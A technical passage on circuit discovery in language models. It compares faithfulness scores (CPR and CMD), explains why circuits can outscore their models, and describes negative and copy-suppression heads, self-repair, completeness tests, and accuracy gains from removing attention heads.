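where Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Mueller and colleagues sort connections by signed score when they compute CPR and by magnitude when they compute CMD, because each order suits the aim of its score.

Suppose two methods each produce circuits at four sizes. Method A's circuits outperform the model and method B's stay close to it.

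| | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.115 | 0.215 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The trapezoidal rule gives each area as the sum of each interval's width times the average of the values at its ends. For method A's CPR, that is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.115. For its CMD, the gaps from 1 are 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which give 0.065 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.215. Method A has the better CPR, and method B has the better CMD.

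The two scores can rank methods differently only because some circuits outperform the model. If f never exceeds 1, |1 − f| equals 1 − f, so CMD equals 1 − CPR for the same set of circuits, as it does for method B, and both scores rank methods in the same order.

### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues measured f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. Because the sizes are unevenly spaced, the circuit with half the connections gets 40% of the weight in the final score, while the circuits with 1% or fewer get less than 2% combined. Both scores therefore depend little on circuits small enough for a person to study. The full model, where f is 1 by definition, contributes 0.25 to every CPR. Random circuits scored between 0.25 and 0.32, so they recovered almost nothing.

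The best method overall was the version of EAP-IG that needs less compute. Its results on IOI when ablated connections carry values from altered prompts show how much the sorting matters.

| Model | CPR, sorted by signed score | CMD, sorted by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.08 | 0.01 |

Since the full model accounts for 0.25 of Gemma's 3.20, the smaller circuits must have had a weighted average ratio of nearly 4. Sorting by magnitude instead produced circuits that differed from the model's score by 0.04 on average. A reader might conclude from the first set alone that Gemma contains a far better IOI circuit than it uses, or from the second alone that the method reproduces the model almost perfectly.

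The excess over the model also appeared on a private test set whose names and objects were not in the public data, where the CPR was 1.89 for GPT-2 small and 3.03 for Gemma. The excess varied by task. For Llama, the CPR was 2.08 on IOI, 0.99 on arithmetic and 1.05 on simple multiple-choice questions.

Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask by penalising KL divergence from the full model. It had a lower CPR on IOI, 0.97 in GPT-2 small and 0.98 in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.03 in both. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the method optimises for preserving the model's behaviour and not for finding helpful parts. Even so, its CPR reached 1.17 for Qwen on multiple-choice questions.

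None of the IOI results can mean that the circuits choose the right name more often than the models, because all four models have an accuracy of 1.00 when the choice is restricted to the two names. Accuracy is lower when a model may produce any token: 0.71 for Llama, 0.83 for Gemma, 0.92 for GPT-2 small and 0.99 for Qwen. But a larger gap between "Mary" and "John" doesn't show that "Mary" has overtaken a third token, such as "the". On the easy half of ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's accuracy is 0.79, so a circuit could correct some of its answers. A CPR of 1.53 there is compatible with such corrections but isn't evidence of them, because CPR is calculated from logit differences.

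CPR and CMD also don't show whether a method has found the right connections. To test this, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to perform IOI with a known circuit, then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations at every layer did best, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28, although in GPT-2 small it had the benchmark's highest CPR on IOI, 2.30, and a CMD of 0.02. This comparison is indirect because the known circuit is in a different model, but it is a reason not to treat either score as a measure of correctness.

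### The case for rewarding performance

Some researchers treat it as a success when a circuit outperforms its model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a small network to compress the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads into discrete codes. They used only ten prompts, five of them corrupted so that they had no right answer, and selected the heads whose codes appeared on the intact prompts but not on the corrupted ones. Under the heading "Identified circuits outperform or match the full model", they report a 40-head IOI circuit with a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the model.

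That is an excess of 2%, and the method had not selected heads for their effect on the logit difference. It also found the negative heads, so it was not biased against them as ACDC is when it uses logit difference. On the greater-than task, the text describes the circuit as "significantly surpassing" GPT-2, but the circuit's reported probability difference was 76.54%, compared with 76.96% for the model. The circuit did better only in how sharply it separated valid years from invalid ones, at 5.76% against 5.57%.

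In the same comparison, O'Neill and Bui report a larger excess for the hand-built 26-head IOI circuit, whose logit difference of 4.11 is 116% of the model's. Conmy and colleagues, who defined that circuit by its connections and used prompts from a single template, measured 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model. Whether this circuit beats GPT-2 small at all therefore also depends on how it is measured.

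*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) makes a fuller case for CPR. Ordinary gradients, like exact patching, measure the effect of one change at a time. If a head attends to two tokens that carry the same information, ablating its attention score for either one changes little, because the head shifts its attention to the other. Both scores then look unimportant, although ablating them together would matter. The paper's method allows for this by computing gradients as if attention were spread more evenly. It also holds the normalisation of the residual stream fixed and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

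With these changes, the average CPR on MIB rose from 1.56 for EAP-IG to 2.13, with a high of 3.54 for Gemma on IOI. On this basis, Edin and colleagues describe their method as more faithful than its rivals, though on CMD it was only comparable to EAP-IG. They suggest that the method is better at telling helpful connections from opposing ones, which CMD doesn't measure because it sorts connections by magnitude.

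They also object that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting opposing components. Such a component has a large negative score, so it enters the circuit early because of its magnitude and lowers f. A simple example supports this objection. Suppose a model has six helpful connections worth +0.5 each and one opposing connection worth −1.0, for a total score of 2.0. A method with accurate scores adds the opposing connection first, so f starts at −0.5 and climbs slowly to 1, giving a CMD of 0.82. A method that mistakenly scores the opposing connection at 0 adds it last and gets a lower CMD of 0.39, even though its circuits outperform the model by up to 50%.

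However, the penalty depends on how the contributions are distributed. In the four-connection example, one helpful connection is larger than the opposing one, so it enters first. Sorting by accurate magnitudes then gives a CMD of 0.275, while overlooking the opposing connection gives 0.35. The objection is therefore strongest for models in which a few strong opposing components offset many weak helpful ones. It is an argument against building circuits in order of magnitude, but it doesn't show that a circuit with a ratio of 3.54 represents the model better than one with a ratio of 1.

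### The case for replication

Other researchers treat a ratio of exactly 1 as the target. Hsu and colleagues present their circuits as successful because they replicate the original model's behaviour, with a ratio of 1, using fewer components than circuits from competing methods. On this view, a smaller circuit is an improvement only if its score matches the model's.

The organisers of a shared task based on MIB kept both scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on circuit methods from three teams. The strongest entry on CPR averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Another team, Nikankin and colleagues, changed how connections are chosen. They recomputed each connection's score on resampled training prompts and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. They then filled a chosen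 proportion of the circuit with the most positive connections and the rest by magnitude, so the balance between the two sorting orders can be adjusted.

Their entry had a CPR of 3.01 and a CMD of 0.04 for Gemma on IOI. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent connections and mixing the two kinds may make circuits behave more like the whole model. The high CPR shows that the same general approach can still produce circuits that score far above the whole model.

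Ratios above 1 still appeared in 2026, even in work that aimed at replication, such as Senthil Kumar's adapted IOI circuit, which had a ratio of 1.23. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.85 but no maximum. A researcher who wants the circuit to match the model needs both limits, such as 0.85 and 1.15, and should apply them under the same ablation method that produces the reported score.

### Choosing an objective and checking its effect

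Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid. CPR suits someone who wants to know which parts of a model support a behaviour, and CMD suits someone who wants to explain the whole algorithm, including the parts that make it worse. A problem arises when a paper optimises for CPR but claims to explain the full model. Such an explanation has to account for the model's uncertainty as well as its success, so CMD, which measures distance from the model, is the more relevant score. A high CPR supports the narrower claim that the method is good at finding connections that help.

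Anyone with a circuit at 133% can check how much the objective contributed. If the search used ACDC, they can rerun it with KL divergence at several thresholds, including very small ones, and see whether the excess remains. If it used attribution scores, they can build a second circuit of the same size by ranking the same scores by magnitude.

The second comparison holds the circuit's size fixed, so each opposing connection added replaces a helpful one. A fall from 133% to 100% could come from either change. Adding the most negative connections to the original circuit without removing any others separates the two effects. If the ratio then falls to about 100%, those connections account for most of the excess.

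## Finding omitted components that work against the correct answer

If restoring the most negative connections removes most of the excess, the next step is to identify the components they belong to and what those components do. Researchers have studied this most closely in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, where two attention heads produce most of the direct effect against the correct name.

### Restoring components singly and in groups

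Start with a circuit C that outscores the full model N. For any group G of omitted components, the effect of restoring it is

r(G) = m(C ∪ G) − m(C)

where C ∪ G is the circuit with G switched back on. A negative r(G) means that restoring the group lowers the score.

1. List every component outside the circuit, and measure m(C) and m(N) on the same prompts with the same ablation rule.
2. Restore each omitted component by itself and sort the results by r.
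3. Restore the most negative ones together, adding one at a time, and note when the score reaches m(N).
4. Restore random groups of the same size for comparison.
5. Ablate the suspects from the full model, singly and together. If they oppose the right answer there too, the score should rise.

The last step is necessary because a restored component receives only the input the circuit gives it. A head that responds to a signal the circuit lacks will look harmless in step 2. For a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, step 2 takes only 118 runs. Testing every pair would take 6,903, and testing every larger group is impossible, so a researcher needs some idea of which heads work together.

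### The heads that pick the name

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small solves IOI in roughly three steps: find the names in the prompt, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. In the table, 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10, and the roles refer to the usual prompt, in which "Mary" is the correct answer and "John" is repeated.

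| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about "John" to the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the same repetition using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
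| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 (most like name movers); 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 (less like them) | mostly copy names, and matter more when the name movers are gone |

The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, the repeated name. These four heads send the name movers information about which name to avoid and where it first appeared. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with ones that carried the opposite information on both points, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

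"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the output. Path patching replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along chosen routes. In this case, those were the routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it a lot. A researcher can use the same measurement to list heads that may work against the correct answer before restoring any of them.

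Wang and colleagues also passed names through each head's weights and counted how often the same name came out among the five highest logits. The name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the weights reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. The negative name movers therefore lower the logit of almost any name they attend to.

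The 26-head circuit includes both negative heads, and its logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. An appendix table gives the scores needed to determine the effect of removing those two heads.

| Circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Without either negative head | 4.07 |
| With 10.7 restored | 3.13 |
| With 11.10 restored | 3.27 |

Without the two heads, the circuit scores 114% of the full model, and restoring either one takes it below the model. A researcher who stopped as soon as the score fell to the full model's score, m(N), would identify one head and miss the other. The circuit also lacks some of the model's helpful components, so it takes less opposition to bring it down to 3.56. The 114% is approximate because the same table lists 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. Still, restoring either head clearly lowers the score.

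### What the negative heads do on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's prediction, to avoid a large loss when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on a large sample of web text resembling GPT-2's training data and found a more specific function, which works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will repeat one already in the prompt. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
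2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This is called copy suppression. On IOI, the name movers predict "Mary" by copying it from the prompt, which triggers the negative heads in the same way. Because "Mary" is the right answer here, suppressing it lowers the score, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

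Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only its negative effect on those tokens. They then calculated

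share explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(ablated)

where D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, either with the stripped-down head or with the head's direct effect mean-ablated. The result was 76.9%. Copy suppression is therefore most of what the head does, but McDougall and colleagues cannot say exactly when it will act or how strongly.

The head lowers the model's average loss on web text, but it hurts almost as many individual predictions as it helps. Most heads in GPT-2 small's last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. It should therefore be easy to find a narrow task on which a useful head lowers the score. Copy suppression is especially harmful on a task where the right answer is always a copied name.

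These components may improve calibration, meaning that the model's confidence more closely matches how often it is right. Raising the correct token's probability from 98% to 99% reduces the loss by only 0.01 nats, whereas lowering it from 2% to 1% because the model is too confident in another token adds 0.69 nats. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 was enough to change GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall.

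That doesn't prove that the head formed for this purpose. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that negative heads may correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or may compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. The last theory can't be the whole explanation, since they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

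A circuit without the negative heads scores higher on IOI but doesn't explain why the full model favors "Mary" less strongly than the name movers alone would. It also leaves out part of the explanation for what happens when the name movers are removed.

### Self-repair and backup heads

Ablating the three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensate. Researchers use the term self-repair for this effect, in which later components change their output to make up for the loss of an earlier one.

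Copy suppression can produce self-repair even if no head takes over the copying. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less from the score. Wang and colleagues found that both negative heads became less harmful after the ablation and that head 10.7 began to help.

Backup heads instead raise the logits of names they attend to, but they attend less to a name that the name movers are already promoting. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to and copy "Mary" more. These heads vary in behavior because Wang and colleagues chose them by the size of their effect after the ablation. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and one attends mainly to "John" and promotes it.

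McDougall and colleagues measured how much the ablation changed each later component's contribution to the logit difference, then divided each change by the total. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. What triggers the backup heads is less clear. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary" had little effect on most backup heads, so those heads must be responding to something else in that output.

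Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. That may be true of the backup heads, but the Pythia models that show copy suppression were trained without dropout.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 10.7 acts a layer before 11.10, so when it suppresses a token, 11.10 has less left to suppress. If a researcher ablates only 10.7, 11.10 suppresses the answer more, and the ablation understates how strongly 10.7 had opposed it. The appendix scores fit this account, since removing both heads raised the score by more than the two separate removals combined, whichever figure one uses for the intact circuit.

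### Completeness

Self-repair is one reason a circuit can match the model's score while missing important parts. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. C₁ alone scores as well as the model, so it is faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. Ablating all of C₁'s components in both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still answers correctly through C₂.

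Completeness is the requirement that circuit and model stay similar under every ablation of this kind. For each set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|m(C∖K) − m(N∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K and N∖K are the circuit and the full model with K ablated. When K is empty, this is just the ordinary gap between them, 0.46 for the IOI circuit.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. They then used a greedy search, which adds one head at a time to K to maximize the score. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. These sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing. Three of the four sets they list include head 10.7.

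A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Leaving out the negative heads raises the score and leaving out the backup heads lowers it, so the two omissions probably cancel out. Ablating random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that this circuit was incomplete, because the full model scored much higher than the circuit after the same ablations.

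The invented circuit at 133% shows when further ablation helps. Suppose its missing head cancels a quarter of whatever the helpful heads contribute, as a copy-suppression head might. Before further ablation, the circuit scores 4.0 and the model 3.0. Ablating half of the helpful contribution from both lowers the scores to 2.0 and 1.5, which shrinks the gap from 1.0 to 0.5, so the circuit's higher initial score is the clearest sign of the omission. But if the circuit also lacks a quarter of the helpful contribution, both score 3.0 at first. Ablating the circuit's remaining helpful heads from both then leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 0.75, which exposes the missing parts.

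Hanna and colleagues say that a complete circuit should include components that inhibit performance, so they selected connections by the magnitude of their scores, ignoring the sign. They expect many circuits to reach a given level of faithfulness, but few to be both faithful and complete.

Hanna and colleagues didn't test their circuits for completeness, because the test takes a lot of computation and it isn't clear which ablations are sensible. This left them unsure about one of their best results. On a task in which the model names a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other", a circuit found with EAP-IG and KL divergence fully matched the model, while circuits based on exact patching scores did worse. Hanna and colleagues warn that the first circuit may have scored so well because it left out important heads that work against the answer.

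### Effects that do not add up

Ablating heads one group at a time can give a misleading picture even when every measurement is accurate. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ablated the name movers, backups and negative heads in GPT-2 small, separately and together. If two groups acted independently, removing both would change the logit difference by the sum of their separate effects. These are the results under mean ablation:

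| Heads removed | Change in logit difference | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| **One prompt template** | | |
| Name movers | −0.463 | |
| Backups | −0.350 | |
| Both | −1.869 | −0.813 |
| **Average of eight prompt conditions** | | |
| Name movers | −0.304 | |
| Negative heads | +2.270 | |
| Both | +0.136 | +1.966 |

The backups look unimportant while the name movers are in place. Once the name movers are gone, removing the backups lowers performance by another 1.406, about four times as much as removing them from the intact model does.

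Removing the negative heads raises the logit difference by 2.270 if the name movers are present but by only 0.440 if they are absent, because without the name movers there is much less promotion of "Mary" for the negative heads to suppress. A researcher who restored the negative heads to a circuit without name movers could easily conclude that the negative heads hardly matter. Researchers should therefore test opposing heads in a circuit that still contains the heads they respond to.

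Of the three pairings, name movers and negative heads also had the largest interaction under zero ablation. Erramilli's figures imply that zero-ablating the name movers alone raised the average logit difference by about 0.1, which would make these heads look like opposing components even though they write the correct name.

Erramilli then tested whether the interaction helps predict ablations that were not used to fit the model, using 239 combinations of removed heads on one prompt template. A model that gave each group a separate effect had an average error of 0.386. Adding a term for the joint removal of name movers and negative heads reduced the error to 0.259, while a term for name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377.

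These results apply to groups of heads, so they don't identify which individual heads interact. Removing all three groups together also had an effect of 0.319 that the separate and pairwise effects couldn't account for. Still, the results give a practical reason to restore heads in functional groups.

### The same labels in other models

Ablating some heads may improve performance only while another group of heads is working. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for indirect object identification (IOI) heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. One search selected heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name, as name movers do, and another selected heads that attend to the repeated name, as S-inhibition heads do.

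In Pythia 1B, ablating the five strongest name-mover-pattern heads raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while ablating the S-inhibition-pattern heads lowered it by 33. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. Instead, accuracy fell by 53 points, from 90.4% to 37.6%, and the average logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47. Ablating the name-mover-pattern heads therefore raises accuracy by 7 points when the S-inhibition-pattern heads are intact, but lowers it by about 20 when those heads are also ablated.

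The 7-point gain is weak evidence that these heads work against the right answer. Ablating random heads in the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. In the other two models, ablating heads with the name-mover pattern lowered accuracy, by 17 points in OLMo 1B and 18 in OLMoE 1B-7B. Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes. GPT-2 small's negative heads attend to the right name too, so a search by attention pattern could mistake them for name movers.

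Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the repeated one on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Xu doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare Xu's results with each other than with the original IOI figures.

Xu recommends ablating heads individually to find out which members of a group help and which hurt. In one task, the prompt says where two people live, and the model must name the city where one of them lives. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads that attend to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. In OLMo 1B, the same search found three heads that helped, one that hurt and one with almost no effect. Individual ablations show the direction of each head's effect but not the total effect of the group, since the five separate gains in Pythia 1B add up to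 at least 65 points, while ablating all five together raised accuracy by only 37.4.

A head can be correctly labeled "negative" for what it writes and still help the model reach the correct answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a negative mover head, 19.1, in GPT-2 medium. Like the negative heads in GPT-2 small, it lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. On IOI, it attends to the repeated name, so it lowers the logit of the wrong answer. In their path-patching tests, it contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. Leaving it out of a circuit because it is "negative" would remove one of the model's most helpful components.

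Merullo and colleagues confirmed that the head's effect depends on where it attends. They gave GPT-2 medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. The model was right 49.6% of the time, and head 19.1 was nearly inactive. When they forced the head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%.

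## Testing whether removing components helps on unseen examples, and why it can

A head that lowers the score on the prompts where researchers found it may make no difference on new prompts. Even if it does, a higher score doesn't establish that the removal got rid of interference. The interference reading makes three predictions:

1. The gain persists on held-out examples, meaning examples that played no part in choosing what to remove.
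2. Removing the part costs something on another task or on ordinary text.
3. The removed part has another use that a researcher can identify.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small fits this description well, since copy suppression hurts on IOI but lowers the average loss on web text.

A gain that comes only from metric overfitting should disappear on held-out examples, but a gain that persists can have causes other than interference. Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions whose answer is "yes" and 400 whose answer is "no", and a model gets 75% of each kind right. After a researcher removes a head, the model gets 85% of the "yes" questions and 65% of the "no" questions right. Accuracy rises from 75% to 77%, and it will also rise on new questions with the same mix, but only because the model answers "yes" more often. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would reveal this.

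The simplest way to test the first prediction is to remove a few heads from the full model. The resulting subnetwork keeps nearly all of the model, so a gain is easier to trace to the removed heads than it would be in a small circuit.

### Removing up to three heads

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, ran this test on three language models with about three billion parameters each: SmolLM3, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first two have 576 attention heads each, and the third has 672. The four benchmarks covered arithmetic problems, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and short programming problems (MBPP).

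For each model and benchmark, they searched a discovery set of 2,000 examples, or 374 for MBPP:

1. Set one head's output to zero at every token position, measure accuracy, and repeat for every head.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal gave the best results.
3. Test every pair and every trio from those ten, which adds 165 combinations.
4. Choose the single head, pair or trio with the largest gain, and fix that choice.
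5. Compare the intact model with the reduced one on a separate test set.

No weights changed. Steps 1 to 3 try more than 700 removals per benchmark, so the best discovery score will be partly due to luck. Step 5 addresses this problem because the test examples had no influence on which removal was chosen.

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The table's last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracies and test set sizes, and do not appear in the paper.

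| Model | Benchmark | Test examples | Intact | Heads removed | Net extra right answers | Lowest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.4% | 83.5% | 131 | 6.1 |
| | BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 77 | 2.4 |
| | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.8% | 77.1% | 130 | 1.9 |
| | MBPP | 500 | 50.4% | 52.0% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 89.5% | 90.9% | 14 | 1.0 |
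| | BoolQ | 3,270 | 80.2% | 82.4% | 70 | 2.0 |
| | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.0% | 76.7% | 164 | 2.4 |
| | MBPP | 500 | 60.4% | 62.2% | 9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 68.0% | 74.3% | 63 | 2.6 |
| | BoolQ | 3,270 | 78.7% | 81.3% | 83 | 2.3 |
| | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 71.6% | 73.8% | 215 | 2.9 |
| | MBPP | 500 | 47.8% | 53.0% | 26 | 1.2 |

SmolLM3 stands out on arithmetic, where removing at most three heads eliminated 44% of its errors. Most of the other gains are between one and three percentage points.

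### Which of the gains could be chance

Qwen's gain of 1.4 points on arithmetic is a net 14 answers. How convincing that is depends on how many answers changed in total. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the appropriate test is a paired one, and it needs two counts: the answers gained (wrong before, right after) and the answers lost (right before, wrong after). If the removal made no real difference, a changed answer would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The standard measure is

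z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

and chance alone produces a value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. For small counts, it is better to compute the probability exactly.

If Qwen gained 27 answers and lost 13, for a net gain of 14, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. If it gained 57 and lost 43, the net gain would be the same, but the probability would be 19%. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP is a net 8 answers. The probability is about 4% if it gained 10 and lost 2, and about 21% if it gained 20 and lost 12.

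Nguyen and colleagues don't report the two counts or any significance test. During the search, they counted lost answers to break ties between removals with equal gains, so the same count for the test set should be easy to produce.

Some of the gains are large enough to judge without knowing exactly how many answers were gained and lost. A model can't gain more answers than it originally got wrong. SmolLM3 originally got 296 arithmetic problems wrong, and its net gain was 131, so it gained at most 296 answers and lost at most 165. Its z is therefore at least 131 / √461, or 6.1. The last column of the table gives this lower limit for every result, and seven of the twelve exceed 1.96. The limit for SmolLM3's HellaSwag result falls just short, but it rests on the implausible assumption that removing the heads corrected every one of the model's mistakes.

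The doubtful cases are therefore Qwen's arithmetic result and the MBPP results, especially the two gains of 8 and 9 answers. A gain of 1.3 points on 10,042 questions is better evidence than a gain of 1.8 points on 500. All twelve changes were positive, which is also some evidence of a real effect. If each change were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all twelve would be positive once in 4,096 attempts. However, the three models share test questions, so their results aren't fully independent.

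Another limitation is that the arithmetic test problems come from the same pool of 20,000 as the discovery problems. The result shows that the gain extends to more problems of the same kind, but it may not extend to arithmetic in a different format. The removal may have changed how SmolLM3 writes its answers more than how it calculates them. A researcher could check this by reading a sample of the answers that the removal corrected.

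### The costs and uses left to measure

*Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* doesn't measure how much the removals hurt performance on other tasks, name the removed heads, or examine what they do. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the first prediction of the interference reading, but they don't test the other two.

Testing for interference between tasks would take little extra work. Each of the twelve removals needs a run on the other three benchmarks, 36 runs in all, plus a measurement of loss on ordinary text. If removing the heads that hold back SmolLM3's arithmetic lowered its reading comprehension, that would be direct evidence of interference. If accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, the heads would look generally harmful to a model used in this way, and a trade-off between tasks would be a poor explanation.

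Repeating the removals with mean ablation, which keeps the constant part of a head's output, would also help. If a gain disappears under mean ablation, it probably came from deleting the constant part, as with the model that began to output "yes" more often.

### A small model in which removal must help

Nguyen and colleagues constructed a simple case in which training succeeds completely but still leaves the model with parts that make it worse.

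Each input is a list of three numbers. U, V and W are independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers.

| Task | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (U, V, 0) | bV |
| B | (U, 0, W) | aU + cW |

Both inputs contain U, but task A should ignore it and task B needs it with weight a. The model is a single attention layer with three heads. With the restrictions that the paper places on its weight matrices, its output is exactly w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are the three inputs and each weight is the sum of what the three heads contribute to it. The mean squared error on task A is

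E[(w₀U + w₁V − bV)²] = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

because U² and V² always equal 1 and the product UV averages to zero. In the same way, the error on task B is (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)².

Training minimises a quarter of the sum of the two errors. w₁ can reach b and w₂ can reach c, so those parts of the error vanish. The rest of the sum, w₀² + (w₀ − a)², is smallest at w₀ = a/2, a compromise that is too high for task A and too low for task B.

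Now suppose that a = 2 and that one head supplies the whole weight on U and nothing else.

| | Weight on U | Error on A | Error on B | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| That head removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |

Removing the head makes the model perfect on task A but quadruples its error on task B, because the head carries U for task B. Someone who tested only task A would see a subnetwork that outperforms the full model. The gain is not due to overfitting, since the errors are exact averages over all possible inputs.

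### Why one head ends up with the feature

This result depends on how the weight on U is divided among the heads, but the loss depends only on the total weight. If b = 3 and each head supplies a third of every weight, removing one head lowers the weight on U from 1 to 2/3 but also lowers the weight on V from 3 to 2. The error on task A rises from 1 to 4/9 + 1, or about 1.44, so no removal helps.

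Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent doesn't divide the weights this way if it starts from small random values. While the trainable parameters are small, a head's contribution to a weight is roughly the product of four of them. Each grows in proportion to the product of the other three, so growth is very slow at first and then sudden.

A simplified version shows how strongly this favours whichever head starts ahead. If all four parameters equal u, they grow at a rate of u³ in suitable units and take off at time 1/(2u₀²), where u₀ is the starting value. A head that starts at 0.02 takes off at time 1,250, and one that starts at 0.01 would take off at 5,000. By time 1,250, the second head has only reached about 0.0115. The first head then supplies the whole weight, which removes the error that was making both heads grow, so the second stays small for the rest of training.

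Each of the three features goes to one head in this way. The random starting values determine which head, so each head is equally likely to carry a given feature, regardless of where the other features go. The clean trade-off in the table requires that the head carrying U carries neither V nor W. V and W each have a 2/3 chance of going to a different head from U, so the probability that both do is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

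That figure covers the case where the removal harms task B only through the loss of U. W is always zero in task A's inputs, so task A improves whenever V went to a different head from U, which has a probability of 2/3. If the same head carries both U and V, removing it changes the error on task A from a²/4 to b², which is an improvement only if b is less than a/2.

### How far the small model applies to language models

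Nguyen and colleagues say their theory gives one possible mechanism for the gains in the three language models but doesn't identify what caused them.

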